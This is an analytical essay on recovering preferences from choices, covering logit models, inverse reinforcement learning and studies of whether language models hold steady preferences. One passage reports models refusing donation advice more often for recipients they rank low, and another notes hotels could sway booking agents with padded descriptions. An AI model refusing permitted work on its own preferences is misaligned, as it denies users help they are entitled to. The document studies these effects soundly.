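All three choose the fast train with probability 0.45 when it saves one hour and 0.40 when it saves two, so a million more choices at $40 an hour would not distinguish them. Travellers who refuse more often than they accept at $40 an hour must value an hour at less than $40, but every value below $40 fits the data equally well.

This problem affects choice matching as much as preference recovery. If the first row describes people and the third describes a language model, their choice probabilities are the same on every question, so a researcher could report perfect agreement however many trials they ran, even though the preferences differ. The solution in both cases is to use questions in which price and time vary independently.

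| Offer | Hour worth $30 | Hour worth $20 | Hour worth $38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour for $40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 hours for $80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 hours for $40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 2 hours for $100 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

One new offer is enough to find the weights. The logarithm of the odds of paying equals the lead, so a probability of 0.45 for one hour at $40 means that the hour weight minus 40 times the dollar weight is −0.2. A probability of 0.60 for two hours at $40 means that twice the hour weight minus 40 times the dollar weight is 0.4. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives an hour weight of 0.6, so the dollar weight is 0.02.

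Real markets seldom provide such clean variation, because faster trains usually cost more. If prices ranged only from $38 to $42 an hour, the weights would be identified in principle, but a researcher would need an enormous sample to estimate them. An experimenter can choose the prices and test a language model on thousands of combinations for very little money. But when the benchmark is a record of real purchases, testing the model on a better set of offers won't show how people would have responded to them.

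### Rewards, planners and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the traveller chooses as the logit model describes, and asked only which weights the model should use. But people also make mistakes, which can look like preferences.

For example, McFadden observed that motorists give less weight to depreciation than to parking charges. Suppose a motorist drives to work every day, although the train would be cheaper once depreciation is counted. The motorist may want to save money but overlook depreciation, or may know the full cost and enjoy driving enough to pay it.

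Computer scientists describe this ambiguity with two objects. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. A planner is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The motorist's behaviour, called a policy, is the result of applying the planner to the reward function:

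planner(reward function) = policy

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the policy. A typical method starts with a guess at the rewards, computes how someone with those rewards would behave under an assumed planner, compares the result with the real behaviour, and adjusts the guess. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations scored 16–24% better on its measure of route quality.

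These methods usually assume that people choose the best option, or that they choose better options with higher probability, as in the logit model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens when a researcher has to infer the planner along with the rewards. They imagine having the best possible data, which is complete and certain knowledge of what the person does in every situation.

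Even then, they prove, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour. The proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever rewards it is given, so the pair fits the behaviour perfectly.

Most such pairs are absurd, but the behaviour doesn't rule them out. The table lists five explanations of the motorist's behaviour. The middle three are Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, called degenerate because anyone can construct them mechanically from the behaviour alone.

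| What the motorist wants | How the motorist chooses |
|---|---|
| To save money and time | Sensibly, except for overlooking depreciation |
| Nothing: every action has a reward of 0 | By driving, whatever the rewards |
| To drive: 1 for driving, 0 for anything else | By taking the action with the highest reward |
| Not to drive: −1 for driving, 0 for anything else | By taking the action with the lowest reward |
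| To waste money and time | By the first planner with every reward reversed |

All five explanations predict that the motorist will drive tomorrow, so a forecaster doesn't need to choose between them. An adviser does, because the first explanation supports recommending the train, the third supports driving, and the fourth supports anything except driving. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the adviser does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

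### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory doesn't rule out the explanation that a motorist hates driving and always does what they hate.

Here, the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any pair of planner and rewards that fits the motorist also yields the motorist's policy, since applying the planner to the rewards produces it. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is the policy plus a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does", so it is about as simple as any explanation can be.

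A realistic explanation is more complex because it has to specify which biases a person has and how strong each one is. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such differences, and the policy alone doesn't determine which of them count as errors. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the degenerate pairs over the realistic one. It also can't rule out the last row of the table, because reversing both the rewards and the planner takes only a few extra characters.

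Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the realistic pair is complex. They support the conjecture by pointing to the variety of known biases, people's disagreements about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple rule for telling preferences from mistakes. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it were false, the reversed explanation would still be about as simple as the realistic one.

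### Ways of ruling explanations out

People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, even though the theorem applies to their judgements too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because no observation of behaviour could establish them.

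A researcher might assume that people choose better when they have the relevant facts. The researcher could then show a motorist the annual cost of depreciation and see whether they switch to the train. A switch would be evidence that driving had been a mistake. Without the assumption, the same switch could mean that the figures had changed what the motorist wanted, or had frightened them into a worse choice. The assumption is reasonable, and most people would accept it, but the experiment relies on it and can't test it.

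Researchers can also watch the same person in several environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which they regard as superficial, comes from the choice of units, such as dollars or cents. Experimental ambiguity arises because one environment doesn't reveal enough, as when every hour costs $40. They prove that a researcher who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove all experimental ambiguity.

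Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for checking whether two environments are different enough. They also prove that some rewards cannot be recovered from any number of environments. For example, a commuter may be happier on sunny days whatever they do. No action changes the weather, so the commuter's choices can't reveal how much they like sunshine. This does no harm unless someone acting for the commuter has to make a choice that affects the weather.

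Both results assume that the researcher already knows the planner. Amin and Singh assume that people always act optimally, and Rolland and colleagues assume optimal choice with some deliberate randomness. Varying train fares, parking charges and journey times would show precisely how the motorist responds to each. But if the motorist overlooks depreciation in every environment, a researcher who assumes optimal choice will mistake the oversight for indifference.

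Researchers can also try to learn people's biases from data, but they need information beyond behaviour. One source is a task in which people's goals are already known, such as professional tennis, where players want to win. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Anderson and colleagues assumed this goal and used where players aimed their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. The researchers attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. Applying such findings elsewhere also requires assuming that people make the same errors when their goals are unknown. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) report that Shah and colleagues ran into serious practical difficulties when they tried to learn a planner and a reward function in separate steps.

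A last reply is that many users don't need the true reward function. Skalse and Abate accept this for imitation, where inferred preferences are useful if they help a system copy behaviour, whether or not anyone holds them. The reply works for a forecaster who expects conditions to stay the same. It is less reassuring if conditions change, as Rawat and Rust show by recounting an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots to walk by two methods and then disabled two of their legs. The robot trained to imitate failed completely, while the one trained by a method that tried to separate the reward from the mechanics of walking could learn to crawl. But the reward was for movement and the demonstrator was a competent program, so the experiment didn't involve the human mistakes that concern Armstrong and Mindermann.

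### Small errors about how people choose

Every choice model is somewhat wrong about people. This would be tolerable if small errors in the planner led only to small errors in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate worked out when this is true for commonly used planners.

They show that if people choose by the logit rule and the analyst assumes the wrong amount of noise, the recovered rewards still rank every possible course of action correctly. This is the scale problem again, and it is just as harmless here. The assumption that people always choose the best option is much more fragile, because under it no error about how people choose is guaranteed to be harmless.

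Errors about how much a person values future rewards are more serious. Suppose a person values a reward next year at 0.9 times the same reward today. Adding 9 to an option's reward now and subtracting 10 next year would leave it exactly as attractive, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. So the person's choices can't show whether the option includes this pair of changes, or a pair a million times larger. If the analyst uses 0.91 instead of 0.9, the small pair seems to be worth 9 − 9.1 = −0.1, and the large one seems to be worth −100,000, which would outweigh everything else the person cares about.

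Skalse and Abate prove that for a broad class of planners, any error in this discount factor, however small, can put the recovered rewards about half the maximum possible distance from the true ones. The same is true of errors about where actions lead, such as how likely a degree is to result in a job.

These are worst cases, and the million-fold pair is an especially strange one. A model that allows only a few weights, on things like price and travel time, leaves little room for such rewards. The problem also doesn't arise when a traveller makes a single choice with no later consequences. It matters most for models of people who look ahead, such as the parents in Mexico deciding on a child's schooling. In experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong assumptions about people's biases also caused large errors in the inferred rewards, and better assumptions reduced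 them.

Many people don't discount the future by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone considering a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the later benefit is worth 30. The person divides rewards one step ahead by 2 and rewards two steps ahead by 3. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

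It isn't obvious which of these choices is the mistake. Somebody who foresees the problem won't buy the membership, and will look just like somebody who gets no benefit from exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in this way, even unlimited data on their behaviour generally isn't enough to work out the best course of action for them.

### What choices over time can identify

Rawat and Rust's review, published in August 2026, sets out what remains identifiable if researchers accept that people are rational. With the noise scale set to 1, the probabilities of two actions a and b satisfy

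ln(P(a) / P(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b)

where Q is the total value of an action, including whatever it leads to later. Choices therefore reveal differences in total value, but not how much of a difference comes from now and how much from later.

Suppose a person faces 10 situations with three possible actions in each. The probabilities of the three actions must add up to one, so the person's behaviour supplies two independent numbers per situation, or 20 in all. That is 10 fewer than the 30 rewards an analyst must find, even if the analyst already knows the person's discount factor and beliefs. The usual solution is to fix the reward of one action in every situation, much as XChoice set its weights for Other to zero.

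Fixing the reward for one option is a harmless convention when a person makes a single choice, but in a sequence of choices it becomes a claim about the person, because it affects how the analyst divides value between now and later. Rawat and Rust stress that a model built on a wrong claim can fit the observed choices perfectly and still predict badly in a new setting. A study of people reading serialized fiction assumed that someone who stops reading gets nothing more from the story. That is hard to dispute, whereas an assumption about what a child gets from staying at home is harder to justify.

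An analyst can easily reproduce a person's behaviour exactly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. The resulting model only redescribes the behaviour, and its predictions can be wrong once actions lead to new outcomes.

However, predictions don't always require knowing the true rewards. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some forecasts are the same under every reward function that fits the data. Their formulas imply that this holds when a policy adds a bonus of known value to one action without changing the consequences of any action, but generally not when the policy changes those consequences. A researcher can therefore check whether the reward functions that fit the old choices give different forecasts for the change of interest, which is often easier than finding the true reward function.

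All of this assumes that people choose rationally. Rawat and Rust note that there has been little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from failing to find the best option or from a false belief.

### Fitting the same wrong model to people and to an AI

Someone comparing people with a language model might reply that the true rewards don't matter, because the choice model is a measuring instrument and its error should cancel if it is the same for both. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) take a cautious position of this kind in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They fitted logit models to language models' choices in a travel-booking task and computed the implied willingness to pay, but they treat the results as descriptions of trade-offs in familiar units, not as a ground truth.

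This is sound as a description, but whether a comparison is fair depends on how each chooser departs from the model. Suppose a booking fee adds 25% to every fare and the traveller overlooks it. An upgrade with a fare of $40 costs $50, but the traveller chooses as if it cost $40. The analyst fits the logit model to the full price and gets a weight of 0.016 per dollar instead of 0.02. An hour then appears to be worth 0.6 / 0.016 = $37.50.

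A language model that has the traveller's weights and also overlooks the fee will produce the same estimate of $37.50 an hour, so the comparison is fair even though both estimates are wrong. If a model values an hour at $30 and counts the fee, its estimate will be $30, and the analyst will report a difference in preferences when the model and the traveller differ only in whether they count the fee. A model that counts the fee and values an hour at $37.50 will appear to match the traveller perfectly, but it will overpay if it books trips for them.

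Differences in noise can also make the comparison misleading when the model has the wrong form. Offers that are close to a tie affect a logit model's estimates most, because the choice is nearly certain on the others. A noisy chooser is close to a tie on more offers than a consistent one. If the first hour saved is worth more than the third, a model with a single value per hour gives an estimate somewhere between the two, and that estimate may differ for two choosers with the same preferences.

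Researchers can check for some of these problems by fitting a flexible predictor, like the network Peterson and colleagues trained on gambles, to each chooser and seeing where it predicts choices better than the choice model does. If the choice model fails on the same offers and in the same direction for people and the AI, its errors are more likely to cancel when the two are compared. If it fits the AI well and people badly, the two exchange rates probably don't measure the same thing.

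This check would miss the booking fee, because the fee is a constant percentage and the logit model still fits both choosers perfectly. The researcher would have to include the fee in the advertised fare. If the traveller then notices the whole price, their estimated value of an hour will fall from $37.50 to $30, while the estimate for a language model that was already counting the fee will not change. To conclude that an hour is really worth $30 to the traveller, the researcher must still assume that people choose better when they can see the full price.

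## Whether a language model's choices come from steady preferences

Correcting the advertised fare helps only if the language model has a steady value of time to find. The logit model can't show that it does, because it returns an exchange rate for almost any set of choices, including choices that depend more on the layout of the question than on the trains. Premise 4, that the AI has steady weights, therefore needs its own evidence. If the weights are to mean for a language model what they mean for the traveller, three things should be true:

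- The model's choices depend on the options and not on how the researcher writes the question.
- Changing one attribute doesn't change what the model assumes about everything the question leaves out.
- The preferences also show in behaviour other than answers to the questions used to estimate them.

### Four invisible characters

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024, revised November 2026), Mohammadi asked language models to choose between two flights. Flight A takes five hours and costs $200. Flight B is three hours shorter but costs $150 more, so it is the better choice for anyone who values an hour at more than $50. Muse Glimmer, a Meta model, chose the cheaper flight with probability 0.438, which suggests a value of slightly more than $50 an hour.

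Mohammadi then added four zero-width spaces after the question. These invisible characters mark where software may break a line. The probability rose to 0.531, which suggests a value slightly below $50. With a fifth, it was exactly 0.500. In Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, five blank lines lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593.

Researchers often check an answer by asking the same question many times. This measures choice noise, but to measure the effect of the wording, they have to change it. A language model computes the probability of each answer from the exact text it receives, so the same text gives the same probabilities every time. After 10,000 repetitions, a researcher would know Muse Glimmer's probability to within about one percentage point of 0.438, but would not know that four invisible characters could change it.

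Mohammadi chose these two cases to show that such shifts can happen, so we can't infer the size of a typical shift from them. For scale, raising the price of flight A by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it by 3.25, while the invisible characters raised them by about 0.37. If the effect of price is roughly linear, the characters had about the same effect as a $17 discount. That is enough to change which flight the model is more likely to choose when the two are nearly tied, but not when one is clearly better. The blank lines had a much larger effect on Gemma, shifting its log-odds by about 2.

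### Dividing the credit for an answer

Mohammadi also made ten small edits to the question, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" and a comma with a semicolon. Together, the edits raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing flight A by 0.50. If the effects of wording and price simply added up, making the edits and raising the price by $150 would lower the log-odds by 2.75. The log-odds fell by only 2.00, because the price rise had a smaller effect under the new wording.

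Mohammadi divides such a combined effect using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each change's share is its effect averaged over every order in which the changes could happen. The table applies the rule to the price rise and the ten edits, treating the edits as a single change.

| Order of the changes | Effect of the price rise | Effect of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise first | −3.25 | +1.25 |
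| Edits first | −2.50 | +0.50 |
| Average | −2.88 | +0.88 |

The averages add up to the combined effect of −2.00. Mohammadi's own calculation treats each edit separately and covers 16 versions of the flight question. If we ignore whether each effect was positive or negative, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the versions in Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B. In two Gemma models, the price change received more credit on three quarters of the versions.

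The same rule can divide the credit for one answer among the words of the question. Mohammadi replaced every word with an underscore, put the words back one at a time in random order, and recorded how much each one changed the log-odds. Averaged over 1,000 orders, the two prices and two travel times received 11.2% of the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer. The largest share went to the final "B" in the instruction to answer A or B. In every model tested, the prices and times, or their equivalents for hotels and smartphones, received a minority of the credit.

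This result is less bad than it sounds, because the question has 49 pieces and four of them would earn only 8.2% of the credit if all had equal effects. In many of the random orders, "$200" also appears while most of the question is still blank, so it means very little there. The table compares each piece's average credit with its effect in the complete question. Positive numbers favour flight A.

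| Piece of the question | Average credit | Effect in the complete question |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (flight A) | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| 5 hours (flight A) | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| $350 (flight B) | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| 2 hours (flight B) | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| Final "B" of the instruction | −1.30 | −2.00 |

The models do respond to prices and times. In the complete question, all four attributes push the answer in the direction a sensible traveller would expect, about as strongly as the final "B" does. The share depends on how the researcher groups the words, and for Qwen it rose from 19.1% to 64.7% when Mohammadi treated everything except the prices and times as one piece. When one flight was better on one attribute and no worse on the other, every model chose it with a probability above 0.9.

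For preference recovery, whether the weights on price and travel time change matters more than how strongly the instruction influences choices. A researcher gives the same instruction with every question, so a constant in the choice model can absorb a steady push toward B, but not the drop from 3.25 to 2.50 in the effect of the price rise. If the edits weakened the effect of travel time in the same proportion, the exchange rate between time and money would be unchanged. If they left the effect of time alone, an hour worth $50 under the old wording would be worth $65 under the new one.

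Wording can also produce a psychological finding that disappears when the question changes. Writing "costs only $200" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight, which is the effect advertisers want. Mohammadi then tried the word "only" in 1,024 versions of the question, made from every combination of the ten edits. The word made the model more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions, less likely in 429, and had no effect in 248. People's answers also depend on wording, but they aren't affected by characters people can't see.

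The study turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so models that reason before answering may be less sensitive. Either way, a researcher can choose several wordings of each question in advance and report how much the weights vary among them.

### What a price implies about everything else

Changing only the price in a prompt can also change what a model assumes about the rest of the situation. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) told GPT-4o mini to imagine seeing a product in a grocery store at a given price, and asked what the product had cost last time. The higher the current price, the higher the past price the model gave. At higher prices, the model also assumed that competing products cost more and that the product would keep for longer.

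These are reasonable guesses about real shops, where a high price often means an expensive shop or a better product, but they spoil an experiment meant to change only the price. Gui and Toubia asked the model whether it would buy each of 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price, and asked about 1,000 Americans similar questions. People bought less as prices rose. The model's purchases rose at first and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

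Inferences like these can distort a recovered weight. Suppose a language model has the traveller's weights but treats each extra dollar of fare as a sign of more comfort, which adds 0.01 to the train's score. Each dollar then lowers the score by only 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, so an hour appears to be worth 0.6 / 0.01 = $60 instead of $30. The model's preferences are steady, but the researcher has measured its response to the fare together with the comfort it infers from the fare. The estimate would fail on a railway where expensive trains are no more comfortable.

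Gui and Toubia argue that the fault lies in the question, which has two meanings. It could mean what customers do when a shop happens to charge $4, or what they would do if an experimenter set the price at $4. The answers differ, so no model, however capable, can get both right from the same prompt.

Trying to fix this by stating the missing facts can cause new problems. When Gui and Toubia specified a competing product's price, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and care about things other than price. As the number of facts about the customer rose from 14 to 30, the predictions first improved and then got worse. Gui and Toubia suggest that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

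They had more success when they described the experiment to the model, including the fact that prices were random. The average gap between predicted and actual purchase probabilities fell from 0.53 to 0.40, though some of the improvement may have come from the new prompt also telling the model to act as an expert on customers instead of as a customer. A gap of 40 percentage points is still far too large for a useful forecast. Fine-tuning on the human survey reduced the gap to 0.11 for kinds of product outside the fine-tuning data, when both the training and test prompts described the experiment.

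Another approach is to measure what the model assumes and include it in the choice model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for medical diagnosis. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, what diagnosis it would give. Suppose a model starts diagnosing the disease when its probability reaches 20%. At that point, the expected costs of the two possible mistakes are equal:

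0.2 × cost of missing the disease = 0.8 × cost of a false alarm

The model therefore treats a missed disease as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it really believed the probability was 50%, the same diagnosis would imply that the two mistakes were equally bad. The method depends on the model reporting its beliefs accurately, so Yamin and colleagues also asked for the probabilities in other ways. Their results did not change significantly.

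### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Mohammadi's work on flights and Gui and Toubia's on groceries show that individual answers can change for the wrong reasons. Reusens and colleagues show how much such changes affect the exchange rates between features and money. Their travel-booking task used seven attributes from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues, which measured what guests would pay for features of a Hong Kong hotel. They combined these attributes into 480 rooms, paired the rooms at random, and told each language model to choose for a user it knew nothing about. The table shows the willingness to pay implied by each model's 240 choices, in Hong Kong dollars. Rooms cost between 1,600 and 3,200 a night.

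| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

People would pay most for the view, while all three language models would pay most for the club. Llama would pay more for the club than the cheapest room costs. The choice model fitted Gemini's choices best, with a pseudo-R² of 0.92, against 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama. A pseudo-R² is 0 when the attributes explain nothing and 1 when they predict every choice with certainty.

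To test whether the values were steady, Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the two rooms. GPT-4o's value for the view rose from 116 to 365 and Llama's fell from 511 to 193, while Gemini's fell only slightly, from 264 to 241. Some of this movement is probably estimation error, because GPT-4o's original weight on the view was too small to distinguish from zero. Larger weights were steadier. GPT-4o's value for the club, for example, rose from 1,349 to 1,473. Paraphrasing the questions affected Gemini least and Llama most.

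The main differences from people appeared in both orders. All three models' choices put a lower value on the view than people's choices did, and a higher value on the club and refundable bookings. So a comparison with people can be reliable even when the exact amounts are unreliable.

The length of a description mattered more. When Reusens and colleagues deleted the statement that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, the models' values for the club fell by almost half, which would bring Gemini's close to the human figure. When they added a passage about sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other models. Hotels could therefore influence an AI agent by writing longer descriptions, although these tests changed more than the wording, because a club that offers breakfast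 is worth more than one that may not.

Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models but left them out of the results. The smaller models' choices fitted the choice model poorly, they tended to pick whichever room came first, and some estimates implied that they preferred higher prices. The table therefore covers only models whose choices looked enough like trade-offs to analyse.

### Students, business travellers and past bookings

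An AI agent will usually know something about its user, so Reusens and colleagues also described a user to the models. When the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so they could not estimate its trade-offs. The other two models chose the cheaper room more than 95% of the time. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything and who wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible, Gemini's value for the club rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562.

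Nobody would pay that much for breakfast and cocktails. The price had almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices, so the exchange rate is unreliable. But a human assistant with the same instructions would also ignore the price. The result shows that Gemini follows instructions closely, perhaps too literally, and isn't evidence that it lacks steady preferences.

Examples of past bookings had less predictable effects. Three examples in which the user chose the cheaper room lowered the value of the club for all three models, as expected. They also raised the value of the view, perhaps because the example pairs were random and some of the cheaper rooms had the better view. A single example in which the user chose the cheaper of two very different rooms lowered every value for Llama and Gemini, but raised five of the six for GPT-4o. Three examples of choosing the more expensive room multiplied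 the value of the club by between 6 and 10.

Even a description that adds no useful information can change a model's choice. Adding "You are a consumer" to Mohammadi's flight question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562. A fitted exchange rate therefore describes a language model and its prompt together, and a researcher predicting how a booking agent will behave should estimate the rate with the prompt the agent will use.

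### Preferred outcomes and better work

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues studied preferences about much larger matters than hotel rooms. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse, and then fitted a utility, or score, to each outcome. The choices formed a coherent ranking, and larger models were more coherent. Later work found similar rankings, some of them disturbing. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about such an experiment, models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe.

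These rankings would be a safety concern if they guided what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They first fitted seven language models' utilities for religions, animals, nationalities and government policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

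Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told the model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a named country. They compared work done for an outcome near the top of the model's own ranking with work done for one near the bottom. Three other language models judged each pair without seeing the promised outcomes.

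| Comparison | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Request for more effort against no request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The promised outcomes made no detectable difference. The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would be less than a seventh of the effect of asking for more effort. The models could have done better work, since they did when simply asked to. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays made a difference.

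The last row complicates the conclusion. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Even with refusals excluded, the models' work was worse than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. So at least one strong dislike of what the work would pay for affected its quality.

A defender of recovered preferences can reply that a preference need not act as an incentive. A translator may prefer that money go to a children's hospital instead of an opera house, and still translate equally well for both. Developers train language models to do good work whoever benefits, so equal quality may reflect that training and not a lack of preferences. This reply is convincing on premise 4, because a booking agent needs steady trade-offs between flights but doesn't need to work harder on the ones it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman's result is stronger evidence against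 the claim that a coherent ranking shows what a model is trying to bring about than it is against premise 4.

But the reply can't excuse every failure. If a preference never appeared outside the questions used to measure it, the fitted utilities would only summarise the model's answers to those questions.

### Advice, refusals and play in games

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's preferences predict some of its other behaviour. They had five leading language models rank 72 possible recipients of donations, then asked in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should support. The rankings from the two tasks were almost the same, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When models had to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

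Asking which charity a model prefers is similar to asking which one it recommends, so this is a modest kind of carry-over. The pattern of refusals is more surprising. Models often declined to give donation advice, and all five declined more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low (correlations between 0.57 and 0.83), although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

As in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models' preferences hardly affected the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues had five models answer reading questions, supposedly to win money for a recipient. Two were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be more accurate for those it liked less, and two showed no clear pattern. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required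 tools, though they had too few trials to detect a small one. They suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences on their work.

Some preferences may depend on the kind of question. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had language models divide money in simple games and found them more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. But the models chose differently when the games' social context was hidden, so predictions based on their choices in the original games would have been wrong.

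*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports a more demanding test, in which three language models played games where self-interest conflicts with the common good. In one game, a player decides how many of ten tokens to put into a shared fund. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the player but more than one to the two players together, and contributions can also help or harm the environment. The model of their choices has weights for the player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the gap between the two, and the environment.

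A model may contribute little because it gives no weight to its partner's interests or because it doesn't plan beyond the current round. To separate these explanations, Abels and colleagues estimated the weights together with several kinds of imperfect choice, including short-sighted planning, random lapses and a habit of repeating the last move. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since the researchers had to decide which kinds of imperfection to allow.

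They also estimated the weights from 15 sets of short choice questions, most of them adapted from research on people. These weights did not consistently predict how the language models played the games. However, choice models fitted to one game kept some of their predictive power in the other two. Part of what carried over may have been habits rather than preferences, and one-off questions can't reveal a habit of repeating moves. Even so, the games are better evidence for premise 4 than a high score on held-out questions of the same kind, because the rules and incentives differed between games.

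Researchers have to infer a language model's weights from its choices, because the weights it states may not match them. Yamin and colleagues asked the models in their medical study how bad they considered each kind of mistake, and all of them struggled to give weights that matched their diagnoses. The models also had trouble adopting weights that the researchers specified. A hospital that told such a model to treat a missed disease as four times as bad as a false alarm would still have to check its diagnoses to find out what ratio it was using.

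## Whether people have steady preferences to recover

A hospital that measures how a language model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm needs a human ratio to compare it with. Premise 5 is that people have such a ratio and that it stays the same from one measurement to the next. People often change their answers, but this alone doesn't refute the premise, because the logit model predicts such changes when two options are close in value.

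Suppose 100 travellers can each pay $40 to save two hours, and 60 do. They might all have the same fixed weights plus choice noise, so that each pays with probability 0.60. They might have no noise but weights that change from day to day, so that each would pay on six days in ten. Or 60 might always pay and the other 40 never. A single round of answers can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same people again can, if some of the repeats come in the same session and others on later days. The table shows how often two answers from the same person would agree in each case.

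| Explanation | Same session | Another day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights with choice noise | 52% | 52% |
| Weights that change from day to day | 100% | 52% |
| Fixed differences between people | 100% | 100% |

Real people probably combine all three. They may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent, so researchers have to disguise repeated questions.

### Who should get the kidney

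In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards, and obesity. Participants answered 60 questions a session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. The analysis covers the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

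People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three repeated questions meant to be easy, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. In the smaller study, with 19 people and simpler patients, the figures for the hard questions were 90% to 95%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study never changed an answer.

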